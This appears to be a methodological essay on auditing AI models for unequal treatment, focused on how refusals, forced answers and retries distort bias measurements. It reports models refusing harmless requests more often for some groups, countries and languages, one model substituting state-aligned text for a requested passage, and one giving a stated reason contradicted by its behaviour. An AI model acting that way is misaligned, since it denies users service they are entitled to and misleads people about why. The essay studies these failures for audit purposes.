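Open-ended audits provide even less reason to impute missing answers. When a model is free to choose a country and replies about "many cultures", that reply is its answer. Yet dividing by valid answers gives the same figure as filling in the gaps in proportion to the answers received. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, 30 of the 60 valid answers, or 50%, named Japan. Assigning Japan to half of the 40 missing responses adds 20, which makes 50 out of 100, also 50%. This figure describes the 60 valid answers without any assumption, but using it as an estimate for all 100 prompts requires assuming that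 the model would have named Japan just as often in the responses where it named no country.

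## Is a refusal itself evidence of unequal treatment?

An auditor can count a refusal without deciding whether it conceals an opinion. If a model answers a question about Americans but declines the same question about North Koreans, people asking about North Koreans get worse service, whatever the missing answers would have contained. This is a refusal disparity, a difference in refusal rates between prompts that differ only in group, country or language. Auditors often delete refusals before scoring, which removes the evidence of a disparity.

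### What a refusal filter removes

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured what this deletion removes. Each of their first 60 prompts described an American or a North Korean with one of six mental health descriptions and asked how the model would feel about the person in one of five situations, such as renting them a room or having them marry into the family. They gave each prompt to three models in two versions, one with the rating scale reversed, and collected 360 responses. A second set of prompts, which also produced 360 responses, asked what should be done in practical cases such as housing assistance or assigning tasks at work.

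The models were small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The filter flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that had fewer than 50 characters. After hand checks, 154 of the 720 responses counted as refusals, all of them from Llama.

| Llama 3.1 | Refused, North Korean prompts | Refused, American prompts | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
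| First set (feelings) | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 2.15 (1.52–3.31) | 38.3 points |
| Second set (actions) | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 33 of 60 (55.0%) | 1.76 (1.51–2.07) | 41.7 points |

The ratio between the refusal rates is lower in the second set, but the difference between them is larger. Llama refused 55% of the American prompts there, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.55 = 1.82 even if Llama had refused every North Korean prompt. The gap is easier to see in the number of answers, 27 about Americans and two about North Koreans. If an auditor publishes both refusal rates, readers can calculate either measure.

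The mismatched apostrophe mentioned earlier nearly hid this result. The original filter recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it counted 20 refusals with a curly apostrophe as answers. Because all 20 were on North Korean prompts in the second set, the filter would have counted 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76.

### Why restoring the refusals lowered the bias scores

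Kashif and colleagues then ran all 154 refusals through seven tools that score a text for bias, to see whether any detected the gap. Two were word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), one was toxic-bert, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four were judge models.

Several tools rated almost every refusal as clean. Toxic-bert flagged none, the Mistral judge one and Bias-Lexicon four. A clean score pulls down a group's average, and the North Korean prompts had more refusals, so their average fell further. The arithmetic is the same as dividing by all prompts instead of valid answers. In the second set, the average Bias-Lexicon score of the answers about North Koreans was 0.98 times that of the answers about Americans. The three models together answered 122 of 180 North Korean prompts and 147 of 180 American ones. If every refusal scores zero, the ratio becomes

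0.98 × (122/180) / (147/180) = 0.81

which is the figure that Kashif and colleagues report. The group that Llama refused more often now looks less biased against than before.

Including the refusals also reduced the measured disparity in the first set, where some tools had found a real disparity in the answers. The Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and the ratio fell to 2.03 when refusals were included. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, so their ratios stayed near 1.

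Only HurtLex moved in the other direction. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 in the first set and from 0.92 to 1.50 in the second. The increase reflected the unequal refusals only by accident, because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in HurtLex. Every refusal therefore contained a listed word, and short refusals scored high because the score is adjusted for length. Without that entry, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.97.

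The Llama judge came closest to detecting the problem. It flagged 17 refusals, and in ten of them it described the refusal itself as unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refused American prompts, because it read one response at a time, without any comparison of how often Llama refused each group. A better judge would have the same limitation, since finding the disparity requires counting refusals across both groups.

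The study shows that a standard filter can remove a large disparity, but not how often this happens. Only one of three models refused, and all three are far smaller than today's leading systems. Every prompt mentioned mental health, so the rates may not apply to ordinary questions about either nationality. North Korea is also under heavy sanctions, so a model's caution may have a cause other than nationality.

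### Ethnicity, religion and nationality

Other audits also show that refusal disparities depend heavily on the model. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group. The other two refused often and unevenly. Qwen2-VL declined 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people.

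In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 downloadable models and separated harmless prompts from toxic ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which Kashif and colleagues also used, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, declined to respond to a user who wrote "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish", on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

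On toxic prompts, a refusal disparity has the opposite meaning. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) hold that the ideal model would refuse every such prompt. They inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 requests for abusive content, such as an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs in technology. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing Gemini at two safety settings.

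In every model, Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among those with the lowest. Among religious groups, the models refused prompts about Jews and Muslims most often and prompts about Taoists least often. In this case, the groups with low refusal rates are treated worse, because the models more readily wrote abuse about them. An auditor who reports that a model "refuses more for Mexicans" has to say what the prompts asked for, or readers can't tell whom the disparity hurts.

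The differences are statistically clear but moderate in size. Cramér's V measures how strongly two things are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For nationality and type of response, it is about 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama, calculated from the published test statistics. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

Khorramrouz and Levy also sorted responses into refusals, partial refusals (which comply but add a disclaimer or ethical caveat) and compliance. Their classifier had an F1 score of 98% on refusals, but only about 55% on each of the other two categories. Human annotators agreed on only 49% of partial refusals. The findings about outright refusals are therefore much more reliable than any finding about caveats.

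### Political topics

Audits of political questions have found some of the widest gaps in refusal rates. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four models developed in China refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

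To test whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions from the same list. The gap between the two groups of models was much smaller on these questions, which general caution would not explain. They think regulation is a likely cause, since Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, but they stress that their comparison does not prove it.

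*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals on a task that requires no opinion. Its system, AI Watchman, prompts models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But on topics that China censors, DeepSeek refused 30.9% of pages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. All the models received the same text, so its content alone can't explain the gap.

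DeepSeek's true rate of non-compliance was probably higher than 30.9%, because Dai and colleagues counted only explicit refusals. When asked in April 2025 to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Their count does not include substitutions like this.

Models from outside China show such gaps too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places, along with political opinions and material that referred to violence. It made all the requests from Australia and collected 13,524 responses in English. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the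 other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not.

| Refusals of flyers and poems | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

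The Board counted evasions as refusals, including a "satirical" poem with nothing critical in it. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% interval is 2.8 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. For several other models, the Board's breakdown of the Taiwan figures doesn't match the totals in its text. For example, the breakdown lists a 25% refusal rate on Taiwan for Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text. If the row labels are wrong and the rows are really in alphabetical order, the breakdown matches every total in the text. The 25% would then belong to DeepSeek-V3.

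Real countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave each model the same political request set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when the setting was China. A model that was cautious about such requests in general would have refused as often in the fictional place. The models developed in China were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government.

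*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that refusals do not differ across countries, because a model that refuses often for one country refuses often for the others too. But it also found that models refused most in Chinese and Russian contexts and complied most in American and French ones. A model can refuse often for every country and still refuse more for some than for others, so this consistency is weak evidence against a disparity.

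### Language

The language of a prompt can affect refusals as much as its subject does. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili, although the prompts covered the same groups. The study suggests that particular English words triggered the refusals. However, a count of zero is worth checking by hand, because searching for English refusal phrases misses refusals in other languages.

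The direction of the difference between languages varies. In the audit of open-ended questions described earlier, missing answers were far more common in Hausa than in German. Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both Chinese and English refused more often in Chinese. In AI Watchman, DeepSeek refused sensitive Chinese topics at nearly the same rate in English (31.4%) and Chinese (30.5%), but the topics it refused most differed between the two languages.

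### When is a difference warranted?

Some refusals are proper. A model should decline to invent stereotypes about any nation, and a prompt that asks for the single opinion of a whole country may have no honest answer. People also decline to answer many of the value-laden survey questions that models refuse. But survey respondents are asked about their own lives, while a model is usually doing a task for someone else. If it refuses that task for some nationalities and not others, the difference needs a reason, just as a housing officer would need one for discussing American applicants but not North Korean ones.

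A model with a good reason to refuse should refuse every prompt to which that reason applies. Qwen2-VL's refusals in *VISTA* usually included the explanation that people should not be judged on appearance. This sensible principle applies to every ethnic group, so it can't explain a 15-point gap in refusals between Asian and Black people. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the claim that it could not make one about "any other political leader", but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

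The Oversight Board cautions that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused. Auditors can still check whether the reason fits the model's behaviour. For example, GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for declining to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer page.

The same approach could settle the question about North Korea. If sanctions explain Llama's refusals, the refusals should be concentrated in prompts about housing or resources, and should rise similarly in prompts about Iranians. Frequent refusals to discuss a North Korean neighbour or colleague would point to nationality instead. Concern for the user's safety is a plausible defence of the protest flyer refusals, since the prompt announced a protest in the country concerned and a user there could be arrested.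 An auditor could test this by adding to the prompt that the user lives in Australia. If the refusals stopped, safety would be a better explanation than deference to the government.

Refusal rates can also differ because the prompts about each group differ. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 60% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the prompts about group A and 60% of those about group B are toxic, the model will refuse 20% of the prompts about A and 40% of those about B, even though it treats the groups the same. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts. In this example, if 40% of the prompts about each group were toxic, both rates would be 30%. The correction changed refusal rates in their own data by up to 2.16 percentage points, so an uncorrected gap of a point or two may not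 reflect unequal treatment. Audits that change only the name of the group, such as those by Kashif and colleagues and by Khorramrouz and Levy, avoid this problem.

Refusals can also differ by chance. AI Watchman normally sends each page once per round. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but when Dai and colleagues sent it 100 more times, the model refused it 75 times. If a model refuses one prompt in a matched pair and answers the other, that single result is therefore poor evidence of unequal treatment. The auditor needs many pairs, repeated runs, or both.

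### The two-channel audit

To keep the evidence that a filter removes, Kashif and colleagues recommend a two-channel audit. The auditor reports the refusal rate for each group and, beside it, the content score among the responses that did answer. They also recommend a separate category for disclaimed answers. Their first set shows why, with the three models combined:

| Response | American prompts | North Korean prompts |
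|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 (11.1%) | 43 (23.9%) |
| Disclaimed answer | 28 (15.6%) | 8 (4.4%) |
| Answer without a disclaimer | 132 (73.3%) | 129 (71.7%) |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

If an auditor counted disclaimed answers as refusals, the totals would be 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, and the disparity in refusals would almost vanish. Counting them as ordinary answers would preserve the disparity but hide that disclaimers were more common in responses about Americans. Much of that difference arises because Llama refused more often about North Koreans, which left fewer answers that could carry a disclaimer. When Llama answered, it added disclaimers at similar rates for both groups, in 18 of 40 answers about Americans and 7 of 17 about North Koreans.

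Refusals and answers can each reveal a difference that the other misses. In the Oversight Board's study, the models refused 41% of requests for a political opinion about both permissive and restrictive places, so comparing refusals would have shown no difference. But the opinions differed. Models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, and 57% of those responses mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China, every time in the government's favour. With the flyers and poems, the difference appeared in the refusals.

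*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals in its score for unequal treatment but also reports a version without them. Each of its 5,600 pairs of prompts describes an invented conflict between two countries, with the aggressor and target swapped in the second prompt. A judge model rates how differently the tested model treats the two countries, from 0 to 15. Refusing both prompts does not count as unequal treatment, but refusing only one does, as does rejecting the scenario as factually wrong for only one country.

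All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. When Abboud and colleagues recalculated the scores using only pairs in which the model accepted both prompts, they found that one-sided refusals and rejected scenarios had caused much of the disparity for some models. This matters to developers because a model that declines too readily needs a different fix from one that argues unfairly.

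Like any score based on valid answers, the content score may compare groups that are no longer comparable. In Kashif and colleagues' first set, Llama gave 40 of the 160 valid answers about Americans but only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans. If its answers tend to score higher or lower than those of the other models, the combined scores for the two nationalities will differ for that reason alone. Scoring each model separately solves this if enough answers remain, but in the second set Llama's content score for North Koreans would be based on only two responses.

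## Should auditors press a model to answer?

An auditor can try to prevent refusals, instead of just reporting them, by pressing the model for an answer. Most value surveys apply some pressure. Of the 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that Libovický lists, 22 asked for a categorical answer, such as an option or a score. Auditors who use the cultural map have a strong reason to press for answers, since a model can't be placed on the map if even one item is missing. But each technique for getting more answers also changes what the audit measures.

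### Instructions and "don't know" options

The simplest technique is to instruct the model to pick an option, and it usually works. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of unnecessary refusals, compared prompts of varying strictness. On a task about offensive language, Llama 3 8B refused 54.64% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.65% when the prompt didn't force an answer, and stricter prompts generally reduced refusals. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, strictness made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also found fewer refusals under stricter instructions, except with Llama 2 7B.

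In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. With the instruction "You must pick one of the answer options", 96% of responses contained a listed option. Without it, too few did for statistical analysis. An audit that uses such an instruction measures which option a model picks when told to pick one, but it can't show whether the model would have offered an opinion otherwise.

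The listed options included "don't know", which lets a model decline in a form that software can read. Rupprecht and colleagues also tested the questions without this option and with the options in reverse order. The table shows the share of responses that were invalid or "don't know".

| Model | Original question | "Don't know" removed | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
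| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.2% | 14.8% | 22.8% |

Removing the "don't know" option gave Qwen a rating on about a third more of its responses. The extra ratings may not reveal existing opinions, because Qwen's and Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted slightly towards the middle of the scale, as people's answers sometimes do when they have no way to decline. "Don't know" answers also reflect more than reluctance, since reversing the list of options made them much rarer. All nine models favoured whichever option came last, which could explain the drop if "don't know" moved from the end of the list to the start.

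Listing "don't know" as an option also departs from the human survey, whose interviewers don't read it out. An auditor who wants to follow the same procedure can leave it off the list and code it separately when a model gives that answer anyway.

### Ten attempts in *Fluent but Foreign*

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models built for India reflect Indian culture better than six global models do. To place each model on the cultural map, they asked the ten survey questions 100 times each, using ten personas such as "an average human being". Because models sometimes refused, especially on topics like abortion, they added an instruction against refusing. They also tried up to ten times to get a valid answer before counting a response as invalid.

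No model matched India on both axes of the map. With the standard English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any Indian model was.

Giving a model a persona can make a question about human life answerable. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that, without one, a model may reply that software doesn't need leisure. But with a persona, the audit measures how the model expects such a person to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues described the respondent as an average person from a named country, the global models moved about 20% closer to India and the Indian models about 6%.

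Repeated attempts leave the question unchanged but hide how often the model refused. If a model refuses with probability r on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid answer in k attempts is

1 − rᵏ

If a model refuses 80% of the time, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The auditor would record a validity rate of 89%, although a user who asked once would get an answer only 20% of the time.

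| Valid on the first attempt | Valid within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 65.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% |

An auditor can't reliably infer the first column from the second, because refusals may be concentrated in particular prompts. If a model always answers 20% of prompts and always refuses the rest, its validity rate is 20% however many attempts the auditor makes.

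Real models can come close to this. In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two defensible actions in 225 short scenarios, at least 30 times each. In 38 combinations of model and scenario, all 30 runs failed to produce a usable choice. These 1,140 runs account for 43% of the study's 2,658 missing English responses. Didenko and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, where repeated responses are nearly identical.

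Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values exaggerate the differences between them. Agarwal and colleagues chose 0.3 over greedy decoding so that a model would not repeat the same unusable response on every attempt. But a low temperature also makes retries less likely to produce an answer when the model usually refuses. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with a refusal 80% of the time and with an answer 20% of the time. At 0.3, the ratio of answers to refusals falls from 0.25 to 0.25^(1/0.3), or about 0.01. The model would then answer about 1% of the time, and ten attempts would produce an answer for only about 9% of such prompts. If the percentages at temperature 1 were reversed, the model would refuse only about 1% of the time at 0.3.

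Retrying has one advantage over discarding refusals, which is that every prompt has the same weight in the average if each one eventually produces an answer. But the answers still come only from attempts in which the model answered, so retries don't remove the bias that arises when refusals depend on what the answer would have been.

Auditors who use retries should report the validity rate on the first attempt for each model and question, along with the maximum number of attempts. This requires no extra queries, since they generate the failed attempts anyway.

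### Scoring that leaves no room for refusal

Agarwal and colleagues ran a second test on 94 opinion questions, in which they read the probabilities of the answer options instead of generating text. They describe this method as "safe from refusal". It measures which of the listed options a model favours, even if the model would have chosen none of them in writing. A model's most probable first token also often disagrees with its written answer. They had to leave out GPT-4o because its raw outputs were unavailable.

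One of their examples shows that people's refusals to answer can be part of a survey's result. When a survey asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 19% of the Indian answers were recorded as "Refused", compared with less than 1% of the American ones. Llama 3.1 8B and the Indian model Sarvam-M both assigned a probability below 1% to "Refused" and at least 98% to "very bad", which only 17% of Indians chose.

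In the two tests of cultural practices, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong. A model that often refused could therefore lose points on those tests while appearing fully responsive on the map and the opinion questions. Reporting how often a model's first answer was valid on each test would let readers separate refusals from differences in values or knowledge.

Software can also restrict a model's output to the listed options, as Ahnert and colleagues recommend for simulating survey respondents. In their open-ended method, the model first writes freely but then has to classify its own text as one of the listed options, so even a balanced reply or a refusal can be counted as choosing one.

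### The case against forced choice

The main criticism of forced answers comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions and four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice.

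Röttger and colleagues listed the options but removed the instruction to choose one. The share of valid answers then ranged from 0% for four of the ten models to 75.8% for a Mistral model. They read 100 of the invalid responses and found that the model argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22 and refused to answer in only six. Most of the invalid responses therefore had content that the test could not score. They argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of any political position.

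Stronger pressure did not reliably produce more valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched in the other direction. These prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, so the switches show the effect of the answer format more than that of forcing an answer. Changes in wording still produced contradictory free-text answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice version.

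### *Break the Checkbox*

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, applied this criticism to cultural audits. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. Every prompt included a persona, such as a married, university-educated man of 52 from Berlin. They asked the ten questions behind the cultural map in four ways:

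- **Forced:** choose from the survey's options
- **Reversed:** choose from the same options in reverse order
- **Open-ended:** respond to a proposition in free text, taking a clear stance
- **Unconstrained:** respond to the proposition freely

GPT-4o converted the free text into survey answers. The main score gives partial credit for answers close to the country's survey result, and a perfect match scores 100%. The table shows the average of the five models' published scores for English prompts.

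| Country | Forced | Reversed | Open-ended | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69.2% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Bangladesh | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 71.6% |
| United States | 58.6% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 66.8% |
| Average | 66.8% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when their answers are less constrained. The English results support this only weakly. One of the two free-text methods scored highest in ten of the 15 combinations of model and country, when chance alone would give about seven or eight. Unconstrained answers scored 3.4 points higher on average than forced ones, but most of that gain came from the United States.

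The results for prompts in local languages can't answer this question, because three of the four Bengali columns repeat the English scores, shifted by one column, for all five models. This looks like a copying error.

The evidence that forced answers are unstable is stronger. Reversing the options barely changed the overall average but moved individual scores by a mean of 8.2 points. GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh fell from 85.0% to 61.9%, and GPT-4's for the United States fell from 73.9% to 49.4%.

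The free-text versions also changed the questions. The forced version asks how justifiable abortion is on a ten-point scale, while the open-ended one asks for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable". Someone who would answer 7 on the scale might disagree with that statement. A difference in scores could therefore come from the wording as well as from the open-ended format.

The forced formats produced no unclassifiable answers. With unconstrained prompts, 5.25% of answers were unclassifiable for Germany, 7% for the United States and none for Bangladesh, mostly on questions about God and abortion. Real Americans rarely leave the question about God unanswered, so these evasions are better treated as missing answers, and as a possible refusal disparity, than as accurate portrayals of Americans. Kabir and colleagues suggest instead that the evasions reflect the individualism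 of German and American society.

### Do forced and free answers agree?

Newer work confirms that the format affects the result, though not always in the same direction. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models respond to the same situations by rating possible replies, choosing between them and writing their own. For each format, the researchers ranked ten basic values by how strongly each model's responses expressed them. Across 17 model configurations, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and written replies and 0.50 between choices and written replies. Some of the weaker agreement with written replies may be measurement error, since other software had to infer the values from the text.

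Forced choices may still be useful for comparing models. In *GYROval*, the average share of secular or emancipative choices rose from 57% when a model acted on someone's behalf to 80% when it judged another person's behaviour. But the models' rankings agreed across these roles more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always came first or second, although some models in the middle of the rankings moved by 9 to 14 places.

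This stability may be partly artificial. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every role, whatever its values. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal such a tendency.

Free-text answers do not always show a model's preference. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings, many on contested political issues, to Llama 3.1 8B, which produced balanced text every time. Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left-wing lean because their forced tests left no room for balance. But a user who asks a model to choose between two policies also leaves little room for balance, and in that case the forced result is the relevant one.

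Auditors can compare models on free text without converting it into survey answers. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) generated about 74,000 passages with 11 models in 16 languages. They scored neutral passages using a measure trained on passages for and against the same topic. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. However, these scores can't be compared with a country's average survey answer.

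### Matching the method to the question

Forced answers suit an audit that needs a complete set of responses, such as one that places models on the cultural map or ranks them on identical items. Its conclusions should cover only what models choose when told to choose. If an audit studies what users encounter, including how often a model declines and whether it declines more for some countries, unforced answers are more suitable. The prompts in such an audit should also resemble real requests, since few users ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10.

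An auditor who needs both the refusal rate and answers to the declined questions can run the audit in two stages. In the first, the auditor gives only a light instruction, such as the request for a whole number in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, and records every first attempt. In the second, the auditor presses the model on the questions it declined and reports those answers separately.

The second stage should also include some questions that the model answered the first time. If pressure changes those answers, the auditor has no good reason to use the other pressed answers to fill in the missing ones. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, makes such comparisons easier because it can run the same questions with token probabilities, restricted options or open text.

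## When should a model be flagged, and which comparisons survive?

Even when pressed, models rarely answer every prompt. An auditor can rank a model with many missing answers alongside the others, flag it (keep it in the results with a warning) or leave it out. The choice should depend on whether the missing answers could change the comparison.

### How far could missing answers move a share?

Let s be the share of valid answers that have some property, such as naming Japan, and v the validity rate. If none of the missing answers would have named Japan, Japan's share of all prompts is v × s. If all of them would have, the share rises by the whole missing part, 1 − v. These are the worst-case bounds:

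lower bound = v × s
upper bound = v × s + (1 − v)

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 responses were valid and 30 named Japan, so the bounds are 30% and 70%. The distance between them is 1 − v, whatever the value of s. For an average rating, the auditor sets every missing rating to the lowest value on the scale to get the lower bound, and to the highest value to get the upper bound. On a scale from 1 to 10, 80 valid ratings of divorce with a mean of 8 and 20 missing ratings give bounds of 6.6 and 8.4.

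The bounds cover every result an auditor could get by filling in the missing answers. They therefore hold whatever the reason the answers are missing, even if there is no opinion behind a refusal.

Model A surely leads model B only if A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound:

v_A × s_A > v_B × s_B + (1 − v_B)

A's lead over B, as a share of all prompts, must be larger than B's missing rate. A's own missing answers already reduce that lead.

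If both models have the same validity rate v, and their shares of valid answers differ by d, the condition simplifies:

v × d > 1 − v, so v × (1 + d) > 1, so v > 1/(1 + d)

A 10-point gap requires a validity rate above 91%, and a 5-point gap requires more than 95%.

A fixed cut-off does not account for the size of the gap between models. Suppose an auditor excludes every model with a validity rate below 90%. Two models at 92% whose shares differ by 3 points would both pass, although establishing their order requires a validity rate of 97%. Two models at 70%, with shares of 90% and 20%, would be excluded, even though their order is certain because the first model's lower bound (63%) is above the second's upper bound (44%).

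Missing answers also leave a smaller sample. If a share s of the valid answers falls in a given category, its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/V), where V is the number of valid answers. When s is 50%, the margin is 3.2 percentage points with 950 valid answers, 4.4 with 500 and 9.8 with 100.

The bounds also need a margin for sampling error, because they are calculated as if the observed counts were exact. If each model received N prompts and the bounds are near 50%, A's lower bound should exceed B's upper bound by about m = 1.96 × √(0.5/N). The required validity rate then becomes (1 + m)/(1 + d).

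| Gap in the share of valid answers | Counts treated as exact | 10,000 prompts per model | 1,000 prompts per model | 200 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 98.0% | 99.4% | impossible | impossible |
| 5 points | 95.2% | 96.6% | 99.4% | impossible |
| 10 points | 90.9% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 points | 83.3% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 91.5% |

"Impossible" means even a model that answers every prompt would not show a clear lead. The table also assumes independent prompts. Translations or rewordings of the same question tend to get similar answers, so an audit that relies on them needs more prompts than the table shows.

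### Which CROQ comparisons survive?

The CROQ audit by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues let models choose a country. Its main measure is references to countries where the prompt's language is official, and it reports enough data to calculate bounds for that measure. The bounds below treat each reference as one response.

| Model | Validity rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
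| Magistral Small | 92.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 Next | 95.3% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.2% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93.5% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 63.7% | 69.5% |
| Command R | 84.8% | 43.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-4o mini's lead over Command R survives, since GPT-4o mini is at least 78% and Command R is at most 58%. The comparison between Claude and Llama does not survive, because the missing answers could put either one ahead. Claude could be as low as 65% and Llama as high as 68%, and Llama's whole range lies inside Claude's.

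By this test, the order is certain for 19 of the 28 possible pairs of models. Two of those, Magistral over DeepSeek and DeepSeek over Llama, pass by less than a point, so their passing could be due to sampling error.

A 90% cut-off would remove only Command R, the one model whose rank is certain, and keep Claude, Llama and Gemini, whose order relative to each other is unknown.

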